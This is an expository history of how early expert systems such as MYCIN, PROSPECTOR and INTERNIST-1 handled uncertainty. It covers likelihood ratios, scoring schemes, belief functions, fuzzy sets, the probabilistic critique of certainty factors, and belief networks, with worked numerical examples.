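MYCIN's developers gave each rule one number and used no prior probabilities, but other groups made different choices in the same years. PROSPECTOR, a program that judged whether a site was likely to hold an ore deposit, used Bayes' theorem with numbers that geologists estimated. INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis across internal medicine, added up points. Researchers also used two mathematical theories from the 1960s: belief functions, which distinguish a lack of evidence from evenly balanced evidence, and fuzzy sets, which represent vague categories.

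### PROSPECTOR's two multipliers

PROSPECTOR's developers faced the same shortage of data as MYCIN's. In *Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems*, Duda, Hart and Nilsson (1976) accepted that without adequate statistical samples a program must rely on experts' judgements. They treated those judgements as probabilities, and modified the method where the judgements were inconsistent.

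A PROSPECTOR rule links a piece of evidence *e* to a hypothesis *h*, such as the presence of a certain type of deposit. Lucas and van der Gaag (2005), in *Principles of Intelligent Systems*, a textbook, explain that each rule carries two likelihood ratios. The level of sufficiency (LS) multiplies the odds of the hypothesis if the evidence is present, and the level of necessity (LN) multiplies them if it is absent:

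$$LS = \frac{P(e|h)}{P(e|\text{not } h)} \qquad LN = \frac{P(\text{not } e|h)}{P(\text{not } e|\text{not } h)}$$

Suppose a deposit has a prior probability of 0.1, or odds of 1:9, and a rule about a mineral has an LS of 20 and an LN of 0.5. If the geologist finds the mineral, the odds become 20:9, a probability of about 0.69. If the mineral is absent, the odds become 0.5:9, a probability of about 0.05.

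A MYCIN rule has no counterpart to LN, since it has no effect when its conditions fail. LS and LN let a geologist describe clues whose presence matters much more than their absence, or the reverse. A mineral that occurs at 2% of deposits and 0.1% of other sites has an LS of 20 and an LN of 0.98, so finding it is strong evidence for a deposit and not finding it is almost no evidence against one. A rock type that occurs at 99% of deposits and half of all other sites has an LS of about 2 and an LN of 0.02, so its presence helps a little and its absence nearly rules out a deposit.

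When several rules bear on one hypothesis, PROSPECTOR multiplies the odds by each rule's ratio. If the geologist in the first example also finds a clue with an LS of 3, the odds rise from 20:9 to 60:9, a probability of 0.87. Multiplying the ratios requires the clues to be conditionally independent. For conditions joined by "and", the program takes the lowest probability, and for conditions joined by "or" it takes the highest, much as MYCIN does with certainty factors.

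### Uncertain evidence and inconsistent experts

A geologist may be unsure whether the mineral is there, or the evidence may itself be the uncertain conclusion of another rule. The natural solution is to take a weighted average. If *e′* stands for whatever the user has observed, then

$$P(h|e') = P(h|e)\,P(e|e') + P(h|\text{not } e)\,P(\text{not } e|e')$$

In the example, the probability of a deposit rises in a straight line from 0.05, when the mineral is certainly absent, to 0.69, when it is certainly present. The formula assumes that the observation changes the probability of a deposit only by changing the probability that the mineral is present.

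If a user has learned nothing about whether a mineral is present, PROSPECTOR should leave the hypothesis at its prior probability. For a hypothesis with a prior of 0.1 and a rule with an LS of 20 and an LN of 0.5, that happens only if the mineral's prior probability is about 7.4%. But PROSPECTOR also needs the expert to estimate the mineral's prior, and an expert estimating from experience is unlikely to arrive at 7.4%. Quinlan (1982), in *INFERNO*, points out that a prior for every proposition and two multipliers for every rule are more values than can be chosen independently, which makes inconsistency "almost inevitable".

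Evidence that should raise the probability of a deposit can then lower it. Suppose the expert puts the mineral's prior at 2%, and a survey raises its probability to 5%. The straight line gives a probability of 8.4% for the deposit, down from 10%. Correcting the 2% would fix this rule, but Lucas and van der Gaag note that the same proposition may occur in many other rules, and the correction would affect them all.

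PROSPECTOR instead bends the line so that it passes through the expert's stated priors. One straight piece covers evidence that has become less likely than its prior, and another covers evidence that has become more likely:

$$P(h|e') = \begin{cases} P(h|\text{not } e) + \dfrac{P(h) - P(h|\text{not } e)}{P(e)}\,P(e|e') & \text{if } P(e|e') \le P(e) \\[2ex] P(h) + \dfrac{P(h|e) - P(h)}{1 - P(e)}\,\bigl(P(e|e') - P(e)\bigr) & \text{if } P(e|e') > P(e) \end{cases}$$

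When the probability of the mineral is 5%, the probability of the deposit now rises to 11.8%. When the mineral is at 50%, the deposit rises to 39%, equivalent to multiplying its prior odds by 5.7. The program uses this effective ratio when it combines the rule with others.

The bent line keeps favourable evidence from lowering a hypothesis, but it leaves the contradiction in place and doesn't alert the expert to it. Quinlan describes it as a way of living with inconsistency. His own program, INFERNO, flags contradictions and suggests changes that would remove them. It also makes no assumption about independence unless the user asserts it. If two findings each have a probability of 0.8, INFERNO puts the chance that both hold between 0.6 and 0.8, whereas PROSPECTOR uses 0.8. Because INFERNO assumes so little, its conclusions can be too broad to be useful. *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference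 Models I* (Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues, 2013) found PROSPECTOR's answers generally accurate on artificial problems that fitted its assumptions.

### INTERNIST-1's points

Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician, developed INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh during the 1970s. In *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, Miller, Pople and Myers (1982) describe a collection of over 500 disease profiles that took 15 person-years to compile. Each profile lists the findings that occur in patients with the disease, with two numbers for each finding.

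The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, measures how strongly a physician who sees the finding should consider this disease as its explanation. A 0 means that the finding is too common to help, and a 5 means that it occurs in no other disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, is an estimate of how often patients with the disease have the finding. The import, also from 1 to 5, depends only on the finding and measures how badly it needs an explanation. *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers's own account, gives loss of appetite an import of 1 and a massively enlarged spleen an import of 5.

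The program converts these grades into points. A disease gains points for each of the patient's findings that it explains, based on the evoking strength. It loses points for expected findings that the patient lacks, based on their frequency, and for findings that it leaves unexplained, based on their import.

| Grade | Evoking strength: finding present and explained | Frequency: finding absent | Import: finding present but unexplained |
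|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | | |
| 1 | +4 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | +10 | −4 | −6 |
| 3 | +20 | −7 | −10 |
| 4 | +40 | −15 | −20 |
| 5 | +80 | −30 | −40 |

The profile of alcoholic hepatitis has more than 70 findings. Suppose a patient has a history of chronic alcoholism (evoking strength 2), jaundice (1) and fever (0), and a biopsy shows Mallory bodies (3), which are clumps of protein in liver cells. These findings add 10 + 4 + 1 + 20 = 35 points to the disease's score. Loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, but the patient's appetite is normal, which subtracts 15. The patient also has a finding of import 3 that is not in the profile, which subtracts another 10. If the physician has entered nothing else, the score is 10.

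A patient may have several diseases at once, so the program treats only some of the diseases on its list as competitors. Two diseases compete if together they explain no more of the findings than one of them does alone. Suppose a patient has jaundice, dark urine and a swollen toe. Hepatitis and a gallstone each explain the first two findings, and together they explain nothing more, so they compete. Gout explains the toe, so the patient may have it along with either of them.

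INTERNIST-1 concludes the leading diagnosis when its score is at least 90 points above that of its nearest competitor. The developers chose 90 because it slightly exceeds the 80 points for a finding that occurs in only one disease. If the lead is smaller, the program asks more questions, and its approach depends on how close the race is:

- If the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind, it asks about findings that are specific to the leader.
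- If two to four diagnoses are within 45 points of the top, it asks whatever would best spread their scores.
- If five or more are that close, it asks about findings that they should almost always produce, in the hope of eliminating some.

After reaching a diagnosis, the program sets aside every finding that the disease can explain and starts again on the rest. It gives a bonus to diseases linked to the one it has just diagnosed. If it runs out of questions before any diagnosis has a sufficient lead, it normally lists the candidates in order of score without choosing one.

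### Nineteen hospital cases

Miller and colleagues tested the program on difficult cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses, 43 in total, were all in the program's collection. They compared the program with the hospital's clinicians and with the experts who had discussed the cases for the journal. They counted a diagnosis as definitive if the program or physician gave it outright, and as tentative if it came first on an unresolved list.

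| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitive, right | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Tentative, right | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Definitive, wrong | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Tentative, wrong | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The program found 25 of the 43 diagnoses, compared with 28 for the clinicians and 35 for the discussants. This is a strong result for a simple scoring scheme, but the test used only cases whose correct diagnoses were in the program's collection. The developers estimated that this collection covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine, and they judged the program too unreliable for clinical use.

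The program's most common fault, which occurred six times, was attributing a finding to the wrong disease. In one case, it attributed the patient's low potassium to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disorder caused by liver failure. Low potassium can help bring on that disorder, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium. It could not do so because the profiles mixed the causes of a disease with its effects. The program also could not withdraw a diagnosis once it had reached one.

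### What the score shows about the chance of being right

A lead of 90 points means that a disease accounts for the findings much better than its listed competitors, but not how often such a disease is the right one, which could be 95% of the time or 60%. Miller and colleagues state that the absolute score does not matter, and Myers contrasts this with Bayesian programs. A physician using the 10% treatment threshold from the first section could not compare it with any number of points.

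The same lead does not always mean the same thing. A disease with no competitors wins immediately, however low its score, and the program relaxes its standard when it has no useful questions left. If the true disease is missing from the collection, another may still lead by 90 points. Scores also depend on how the profiles are written. Myers recalls that diseases affecting many organs had an advantage because their profiles were longer, so the team had to divide them into parts. If a finding was accidentally left out of a profile, the program counted it against the disease.

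Related findings add to the distortion. Patients with raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually also have bilirubin in the urine, but INTERNIST-1 awards points for both. Miller and colleagues found that this favoured the most common explanation for a group of findings. Evoking strengths make the problem worse because they partly reflect how common a disease is, so a common disease gains that advantage again with every finding. In *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, Heckerman and Miller later tested two probabilistic interpretations of the evoking strengths, one based on their definition and the other on how the scoring used them.

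The hospital cases allow a crude check of confidence against outcomes. INTERNIST-1 was right in 17 of its 22 definitive diagnoses (77%) and 8 of its 14 tentative ones (57%). The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few diagnoses it could easily have arisen by chance. The hospital's clinicians were right in 74% of their definitive diagnoses and the discussants in 73%, so the program's definitive diagnoses were about as reliable as the physicians', though it made them less often.

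Some programs ranked possible diagnoses without assigning them probabilities. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, thought the long lists these programs produced did little to narrow a diagnosis but gave physicians a useful checklist of possibilities. They also objected that the programs could not explain how they had reached their conclusions.

### Belief functions: ignorance and even odds

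Quinlan lists two complaints about using a single probability for each proposition: 0.5 might be accurate to within 0.001 or only to within 0.3, and it might result from strong evidence on both sides or from no evidence at all. The statistician Arthur Dempster developed a theory in the 1960s that distinguishes these cases, and Glenn Shafer extended it in a 1976 book. In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe proposed replacing MYCIN's combining formula with the theory, but they had not built it into the program.

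Their example is a patient whose jaundice must have one of four causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. The first two lie within the liver and the others outside it. If the physician has no evidence about the cause, a probabilistic program might give each one 0.25, making a cause inside the liver as likely as one outside it. It would give the same figures if good records showed that each cause accounts for a quarter of such patients.

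Dempster-Shafer theory lets a physician assign belief to a set of hypotheses without dividing it among the members. A physician with no evidence assigns all the belief, a total of 1, to the full set of four causes, while one with good records assigns 0.25 to each cause. Each hypothesis then has a range. The lower end, called belief, is the total assigned to the hypothesis or to any part of it. The upper end, called plausibility, is 1 minus the belief in the opposite. For the hypothesis that the cause is inside the liver, the range is 0 to 1 for the physician with no evidence and exactly 0.5 for the one with records.

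Suppose the physician starts with no evidence about the cause, and a finding then supports a cause inside the liver to a degree of 0.6. The set "hepatitis or cirrhosis" gets 0.6, and the other 0.4 stays on the full set. In ordinary probability, the 0.4 would have to go to gallstones and cancer. MYCIN's expert had rejected the same kind of conclusion about streptococcus.

A second finding counts against hepatitis to a degree of 0.7, which puts 0.7 on "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" and 0.3 on the full set. Dempster's rule multiplies each amount from one finding by each amount from the other and assigns the product to the diagnoses that the two sets share. "Hepatitis or cirrhosis" and "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer" share only cirrhosis, so cirrhosis gets 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The table shows the ranges at each of these steps and after a third finding, which supports hepatitis to a degree of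 0.8.

| Evidence so far | Hepatitis | Cirrhosis | Cause inside the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| For a cause inside the liver, 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Also against hepatitis, 0.7 | 0 to 0.30 | 0.42 to 1 | 0.6 to 1 |
| Also for hepatitis, 0.8 | 0.55 to 0.68 | 0.19 to 0.45 | 0.82 to 1 |

The third finding conflicts with the others. Products totaling 0.56 fall on pairs of sets with nothing in common, such as "hepatitis" and "cirrhosis". Dempster's rule discards these products and divides the rest by 0.44 so that they add up to 1 again. The narrow range for hepatitis in the last row therefore does not show that more than half of the combined belief fell on contradictions. If the conflict were total, the rule would require dividing by zero.

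When two rules support the same conclusion, the theory gives the same result as MYCIN's formula. For example, 0.4 and 0.7 combine to 0.82. The methods differ when rules disagree. If one rule supports a hypothesis to a degree of 0.8 and another opposes it equally, MYCIN returns a certainty factor of 0, the same as if it had no evidence. Dempster's rule distinguishes the two cases, which answers Quinlan's second complaint. It leaves a belief of 0.44 on each side, so the range is 0.44 to 0.56, whereas with no evidence it would be 0 to 1.

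Such a range is not always enough to decide what to do. Before the third finding, the range for hepatitis was 0 to 0.30. If treatment is worthwhile when the probability is above 0.10, the physician needs more evidence or a rule for choosing a figure within the range. A range is also harder to check against outcomes than a probability, and a range from 0 to 1 can never be wrong.

Computation was another obstacle. Four hypotheses have 16 subsets, and each added hypothesis doubles the number. Gordon and Shortliffe adopted a shortcut that keeps the computation manageable if every rule supports or opposes a single hypothesis, as MYCIN's rules did. But the theory was attractive because it let evidence support a whole group of hypotheses. They admitted that some of MYCIN's rules listed individual organisms with certainty factors "based more on guesswork than on solid data", when the evidence pointed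 to the family Enterobacteriaceae. Rewriting the rules around such families would have made the amount of computation grow exponentially again.

### Fuzzy sets: how far a description applies

Zadeh (1965), in *Fuzzy Sets*, dealt with a different problem, that of categories with no sharp boundary, such as "high fever". A fuzzy set assigns each object a grade of membership from 0 to 1, so a temperature of 38.5 °C might belong to "high fever" to a degree of 0.6.

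This 0.6 measures how well the phrase "high fever" fits a known temperature, so a more accurate thermometer would not move it towards 0 or 1. It can look like a probability, but a 60% probability of infection concerns an unknown fact that a laboratory test could settle. Calibration applies only to the probability, because no later event can show whether 38.5 °C was a high fever.

Fuzzy grades and probabilities also follow different rules of arithmetic. Fuzzy sets commonly use the lowest grade for "and" and the highest for "or". If a bath is "hot" to a degree of 0.5 and "not hot" to a degree of 0.5, it is "hot and not hot" to a degree of 0.5, which describes a lukewarm bath tolerably well. But if a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads and 0.5 of landing tails, the probability of both on the same toss is 0. Quinlan calls the lowest-and-highest rules "fuzzy" formulas and criticizes PROSPECTOR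 and similar programs for applying them to probabilities.

A statement can be both vague and uncertain, as in "there is a 70% chance that the patient will develop a high fever". To check that forecast, someone must first decide what counts as a high fever, for example any temperature above 39 °C.

### What each method asked of the expert

| Method | What the expert supplied | What the program returned |
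|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | One certainty factor per rule | A certainty factor from −1 to +1 |
| PROSPECTOR | LS and LN for each rule, and a prior for each proposition | A probability |
| INTERNIST-1 | Evoking strength and frequency for each finding in each disease, and an import for each finding | A score in points |
| Belief functions | For each piece of evidence, the hypotheses it supports and how strongly | A range |
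| Fuzzy sets | A grade of membership for each value that a vague term might cover | A grade of membership |

These demands differ in both kind and number. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues had people build expert systems with six methods to compare how easy the methods were to use (*Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, 2013).

A geologist estimates an LS by comparing sites that have a deposit with sites that do not. The LS does not depend on how common deposits are, so a geologist can reuse the rule in another region with a new prior. An evoking strength is less portable because it depends on how common the disease is and on every other disease that could cause the same finding. A physician in a country with different diseases might need different numbers throughout.

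INTERNIST-1's frequencies are the easiest of these numbers to check, because a researcher only has to count how many patients with the disease had the finding. But according to Miller and colleagues, the medical literature lacked true quantitative information in most cases, so the frequencies were also judgements, which the team made after reviewing what was available.

With belief functions, experts no longer had to divide their support among hypotheses that the evidence did not distinguish, but the degree of support was no easier to define. Gordon and Shortliffe suggested using MYCIN's existing certainty factors, unchanged, as the degrees of support, which would have carried the factors' mixed meaning into the new theory.

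## 1976 to 1992: what the certainty numbers meant in terms of probability

In 1976, Shortliffe and Buchanan presented certainty factors as an alternative to probability theory. Over the next sixteen years, researchers worked out what the numbers would have to mean for MYCIN's arithmetic to be correct. They found that the numbers would have to be rescaled likelihood ratios, which the experts had probably not been supplying, and that the pieces of evidence would have to be more independent than they usually are.

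### Assumptions behind the formulas

*Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, a 1976 paper by Adams at Massachusetts General Hospital, showed that much of MYCIN's model follows from probability theory. For example, two findings might count against a hypothesis with measures of disbelief of 0.3 and 0.2. By definition, the first leaves 70% of the hypothesis's probability and the second leaves 80%. If the findings are independent, together they leave 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, a disbelief of 0.44, which matches MYCIN's formula. The same argument applies to findings in favour of a hypothesis, except that they reduce the probability that the hypothesis is false.

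For evidence in favour of a hypothesis, the derivation needs the findings to be independent both among all patients and among those for whom the hypothesis is false. For evidence against it, they must be independent among all patients and among those for whom it is true. Shortliffe and Buchanan did not mention in their paper the limits this places on the numbers. Independence among all patients is a strong assumption, because two signs of the same disease usually occur together in any population that includes people who have it. Most Bayesian programs of the time assumed independence only among patients with the same disease.

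Adams gives an example in which a disease has a prior probability of 1/11 and a finding supports it with a strength of 0.7. The finding raises the probability to 8/11, eight times the prior. If a second favourable finding is independent of the first, both among all patients and among those with the disease, it multiplies the probability again. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so the second finding can multiply it by 11/8 at most, which limits its strength to less than 0.04. An expert who gave the two rules strengths of 0.7 and 0.5 would contradict the independence assumption that justified combining them.

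Other parts of the model had no such derivation. MYCIN at the time subtracted disbelief from belief, an operation with no counterpart in probability theory. It also multiplied strengths along a chain of rules. Even with probabilities, this multiplication is correct only in special cases, such as when everyone with the disease has the intermediate condition and everyone with that condition has the finding. Adams found no natural set of assumptions that would justify MYCIN's version.

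MYCIN also ranked hypotheses by certainty factor, and Adams showed that this can put a less probable hypothesis first. Suppose the evidence raises one hypothesis from 80% to 90% and another from 20% to 80%. The CF is the fraction of the doubt about a hypothesis that the evidence removes, so the first gets 10/20, or 0.5, and the second gets 60/80, or 0.75. These two hypotheses could both be true, but the reversal can also happen between competing organisms. A rise from 50% to 55% gives a CF of 0.1, while a rise from 10% to 40% gives 0.33. Adams noted that equal priors would prevent the problem, but some infections are much more common than others.

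### The order of the evidence

David Heckerman, a student in Shortliffe's laboratory at Stanford, also found that, under this definition, the same findings could give different probabilities depending on their order. In *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), he considers a hypothesis with a prior of 0.4, one finding with a CF of +0.7 and another with a CF of −0.5. If the favourable finding comes first, it closes 70% of the gap between 0.4 and 1, raising the probability to 0.82. The unfavourable one then halves it to 0.41. In the opposite order, the probability drops to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

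MYCIN's formulas do not have this fault. Van Melle's revision combines +0.7 and −0.5 into 0.4 in either order. Under the original definition, that 0.4 would raise the hypothesis's probability from 0.4 to 0.64, so the definition and the formula cannot both be right. Heckerman kept the properties the developers had wanted from the formula, including that the order of evidence should not matter, and looked for a definition that satisfied them.

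The trouble comes from measuring favourable evidence by the distance to 1 and unfavourable evidence by the distance to 0. Each finding changes both distances for the next one. Odds avoid this, because a finding multiplies them by its likelihood ratio *L* wherever they start. But *L* runs from 0 to infinity, with 1 as the neutral value, whereas a certainty factor should run from −1 to +1, with 0 as the neutral value. The logarithm of *L* has its neutral point at 0 and runs to infinity in both directions, and a suitable function then squeezes it into the required range. Heckerman's choice was

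$$G(x) = \frac{e^x - 1}{e^x + 1}$$

Putting $x = \ln L$ into this gives

$$CF = \frac{L - 1}{L + 1} \qquad\text{and, in reverse,}\qquad L = \frac{1 + CF}{1 - CF}$$

Multiplying two likelihood ratios then corresponds to combining two certainty factors *X* and *Y* as $(X + Y)/(1 + XY)$. In the example, a certainty factor of +0.7 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 5.67, and −0.5 corresponds to 1/3. The prior odds are 2:3, so the final odds are 0.667 × 5.67 × 0.333 = 1.26, which is a probability of 0.56 whichever factor is applied first.

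Heckerman proved that any definition with the required properties must be some rescaling of the likelihood ratio, and that there are infinitely many to choose from. One of them reproduces van Melle's formula exactly:

$$CF = \begin{cases} (L-1)/L & \text{if } L \ge 1 \\ L - 1 & \text{if } L < 1 \end{cases}$$

On this scale, van Melle's revision is simply Bayes' theorem for independent evidence.

An expert's number means very different things under different definitions. The table shows how a rule would change an organism's probability from a prior of 2%.

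| Certainty factor | Original definition | Heckerman's (L − 1)/(L + 1) | Scale that reproduces MYCIN's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 3% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 6% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 16% | 9% |

The developers argued that a CF nearly equals the resulting probability when priors are small. This approximation holds in the second column but fails badly in the others. If an expert gave a rule 0.8 because the organism was about 80% likely, the formula greatly understated the strength of the evidence.

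### Independence given that the hypothesis is false

Heckerman's definition requires the findings to be conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. The second requirement causes most of the difficulty, because "false" usually covers several possibilities. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) illustrates this with three jars of jelly beans. One jar holds one white bean and one black bean, another holds two white beans, and the third holds two black beans. You are given a jar at random and draw beans without looking inside, putting each one back before drawing the next.

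A black bean on the first draw is no evidence about whether you have the mixed jar. The chance of drawing it is one half from the mixed jar, and also one half from the all-black and all-white jars taken together, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the CF is 0. But if you have already drawn a white bean, you cannot have the all-black jar. A black bean then proves that you have the mixed jar, so its CF is 1, and no single number is correct for the rule "if black, conclude the mixed jar".

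The draws are independent if you know which jar you have, but not if you know only that it isn't the mixed one, because you can then predict the second bean from the first. The same problem arises whenever two or more findings bear on three or more competing hypotheses, and MYCIN had 120 organisms on its list. A simple Bayesian program can handle the jars because it needs findings to be independent only within each disease. *The Certainty-Factor Model* points out that MYCIN's developers adopted certainty factors partly to avoid the unrealistic assumptions of such programs, but that certainty factors required stronger assumptions.

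### Belief updates and levels of belief

Adams's reversal still occurs under Heckerman's definition, which gives 0.38 to the hypothesis that goes from 80% to 90% and 0.88 to the one that goes from 20% to 80%. Both figures measure the evidence correctly, but ranking hypotheses by them is a mistake, because finding how probable a hypothesis is requires combining the belief update with a prior.

The opposite mistake is to use a level of belief as an update. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain complaint have a particular disease, and a finding has no bearing on it. An expert asked how certain the disease is in a patient with that finding should answer 0.6. If a program treats that answer as an update, two such irrelevant findings produce a certainty factor of 0.84 and three produce 0.94, because the program counts the disease's frequency once for each finding.

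Horvitz and Heckerman, in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985), argue that both MYCIN and INTERNIST-1 confused degrees of belief with updates to belief. INTERNIST-1's developers described its evoking strengths as somewhat like a posterior probability, but the program added them up as if they were updates.

Accounts differ on what MYCIN's experts were asked. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of Buchanan and Shortliffe's 1984 book on the program, reports that the developers "in effect" asked how much more strongly the expert believed the conclusion after learning the evidence. Heckerman, citing a conversation with project member Larry Fagan, reports that early versions of the rules came from vaguer questions, such as how strongly the expert believed a hypothesis given the evidence. The expert who refused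 to assign 0.3 to "not streptococcus" was evidently thinking of a change in belief, so MYCIN's rules may contain some numbers that represent changes in belief and others that represent overall belief given the evidence.

Even an expert who understood the original definition perfectly could not have given each rule a single correct number, because the number depends on how probable the hypothesis already is. Horvitz and Heckerman consider a hypothesis with a prior of 1% and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99. The evidence raises the probability to 50%, which gives a CF of about 0.5. If other findings have already brought the hypothesis to 50%, the same evidence raises it to 99%, which gives a CF of 0.98.

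The distinction between a change in belief and a level of belief was old by then. The philosopher Charles Peirce had proposed the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as a "weight of evidence" in 1878, because such weights can be added together, and Alan Turing and others later rediscovered it. But Rudolf Carnap, whose work on confirmation was a standard reference in the philosophy of science, used "degree of confirmation" for both the change and the level. Karl Popper pointed out the inconsistency, and Carnap apologized for it in the second edition of his book.

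Heckerman suggested a way of asking for an update that experts might find natural. The expert imagines that the hypothesis starts at 50% and says how probable it would be given the evidence. Doubling the new probability and subtracting 1 gives the certainty factor on Heckerman's scale, so a certainty factor of 0.7 corresponds to a rise from 50% to 85%.

### An alarm with two possible causes

The developers wanted experts to be able to change one rule without reworking the others, which is reasonable for rules that hold without exception. Parallel lines do not intersect, regardless of how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. Heckerman and Horvitz, in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (1986), argue that uncertain rules are different. An expert can add one without editing the others, but the addition may make their certainty numbers wrong.

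Their example is a story about a burglar alarm, which *The Certainty-Factor Model* develops with numbers. Mr. Holmes gets a call from his neighbour Dr. Watson, a practical joker, who says that the alarm at Holmes's house is sounding. Mrs. Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, reports the same thing. Holmes then remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, turns on the radio and hears a report of one. He should now worry less about a burglary, because the earthquake would explain the alarm.

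Suppose a program has these rules:

- If Watson calls, conclude that the alarm is sounding (0.5).
- If Gibbons calls, conclude that the alarm is sounding (0.9).
- If the alarm is sounding, conclude that there is a burglary (0.99).
- If the radio reports an earthquake, conclude that there is an earthquake (0.9998).
- If there is an earthquake, conclude that the alarm is sounding (0.95).

The two calls give the alarm a certainty factor of 0.95, and the burglary gets 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94. The newscast then raises the alarm's factor to 0.9975 and the burglary's to 0.99, although it should have made a burglary less certain.

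Each rule looks sensible on its own, but the reason Holmes believes the alarm is sounding affects what he should conclude about a burglary. He should think a burglary more likely if he believes in the alarm because of the calls, but not if he believes in it because of the earthquake.

Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, with a strength of −0.7, creates another error. If nobody has called, there is no alarm to explain, so the newscast should not change the chance of a burglary, but the new rule would lower it. The alternative is to write a rule for every combination of observations. For a version of the story with one neighbour, Heckerman and Horvitz give a burglary 0.8 if there is a call and no newscast, 0.1 if there are both, and slightly negative values if there is no call. This works, but the number of rules can double with each additional clue. The rules also hide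 the simple structure of the problem, in which burglaries and earthquakes set off alarms and alarms lead neighbours to call.

### The same alarm in a belief network

A belief network, or Bayesian network, represents such a problem as a diagram with a node for each uncertain event. An arrow from one event to another means that the probability of the second may depend directly on whether the first has happened. Burglary and earthquake each have an arrow to the alarm, the alarm has an arrow to each neighbour's call, and the earthquake has an arrow to the newscast. Leaving out an arrow is a judgement that one event does not directly affect the probability of the other. Burglary has no arrow to Watson's call because, once Holmes knows whether the alarm sounded, knowing whether there was a burglary does not change the probability that Watson phones.

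Each event then needs a probability for every combination of its direct causes. Holmes's figures are as follows.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| Burglary | 0.0001 |
| Earthquake | 0.0003 |
| Alarm | 0.95 with a burglary only, 0.2 with an earthquake only, 0.96 with both, 0.01 with neither |
| Watson calls | 0.8 if the alarm sounds, 0.4 if not |
| Gibbons calls | 0.4 if the alarm sounds, 0.04 if not |
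| Newscast | 0.9 if there is an earthquake, 0.0002 if not |

Suppose Holmes knows only that the alarm is sounding. Out of a million evenings, a burglary would occur on 100, and the alarm would sound on 95 of those. It would also sound on about 10,056 evenings without a burglary, mostly for no reason listed in the table. The chance of a burglary is therefore 95 in 10,151, or 0.94%. Now suppose Holmes also knows that there has been an earthquake. Out of a million evenings with an earthquake, the alarm would sound on 96 of the 100 with a burglary and on 199,980 of the others, so the chance of a burglary drops to 0.05%.

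The alarm multiplies the odds of a burglary by 94 when Holmes knows nothing about an earthquake, and by 4.8 when he knows that there has been one. On the scale that reproduces MYCIN's formula, these likelihood ratios correspond to certainty factors of 0.99 and 0.79. The rule from alarm to burglary can hold only one certainty factor, so it cannot represent both cases.

The next table compares the network with the five rules when Holmes has to rely on the calls and the radio.

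| What Holmes has heard | Probability of a burglary in the network | Certainty factor from the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01% | 0 |
| Both calls | 0.16% | 0.94 |
| Both calls and the newscast | 0.06% | 0.99 |
| The newscast only | 0.01% | 0.94 |

In the second row, the rules give nearly the right strength of evidence. A certainty factor of 0.94 is a likelihood ratio of about 17, and in the network the two calls multiply the odds of a burglary by 16. But 0.94 looks like near certainty, and the actual chance of a burglary is about one in 600. In the bottom row, the rules link earthquake to alarm and alarm to burglary, so the newscast counts as strong evidence of a burglary even though the two are unrelated.

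### What a belief network costs

Holmes had to supply only twelve probabilities because some events have no arrow between them. A table covering every combination of the six events would need 63. The number stays small only if each event has few direct causes, because each additional cause doubles the number of probabilities needed for that event.

Changes are easier to contain in a network than in a set of rules. In one version of the story, Holmes realizes that it is 1 April and that he played a prank on his neighbour the year before. The expert adds a node for April Fools' Day, draws an arrow from it to the phone call and revises only the probabilities for the call. If there were a rule for every combination of observations, adding this one would double the number of rules.

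Experts may also find it easier to judge how likely a finding is given a disease than to reason from finding to disease, as MYCIN's rules do. *The Certainty-Factor Model* cites research by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showing that people are usually more comfortable judging how likely an effect is given its cause. Like PROSPECTOR's multipliers, these judgements do not depend on how common the cause is.

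Large networks were still hard to build. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, covered more than 60 diseases and 100 findings. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*, Heckerman (1991) recalls that he and the program's expert tried to draw a network for the whole field and failed. They succeeded when the expert compared two similar diseases at a time, considering only the findings that helped tell them apart, and Heckerman assembled the small networks into a large one. That took about 40 hours. The expert also grouped diseases for which a finding was equally likely, which reduced the number of probabilities to assess from 75,000 to 14,000. By comparison, MYCIN had roughly 500 rules, most with a single number.

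### The developers' reply

MYCIN's developers accepted much of the criticism. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* agrees that Adams had correctly identified the model's assumptions, and that these assumptions could seriously limit its use in other fields. *Major Lessons from This Work* calls the attempt to justify certainty factors by probability theory "flawed". It suggests reading a certainty factor as a measure of how much more important it has become to act on a conclusion. This reading fits the mixed numbers that the experts supplied. However, it loses the main advantage of Heckerman's interpretation, because patient records can confirm or correct a likelihood ratio but not a measure of importance.

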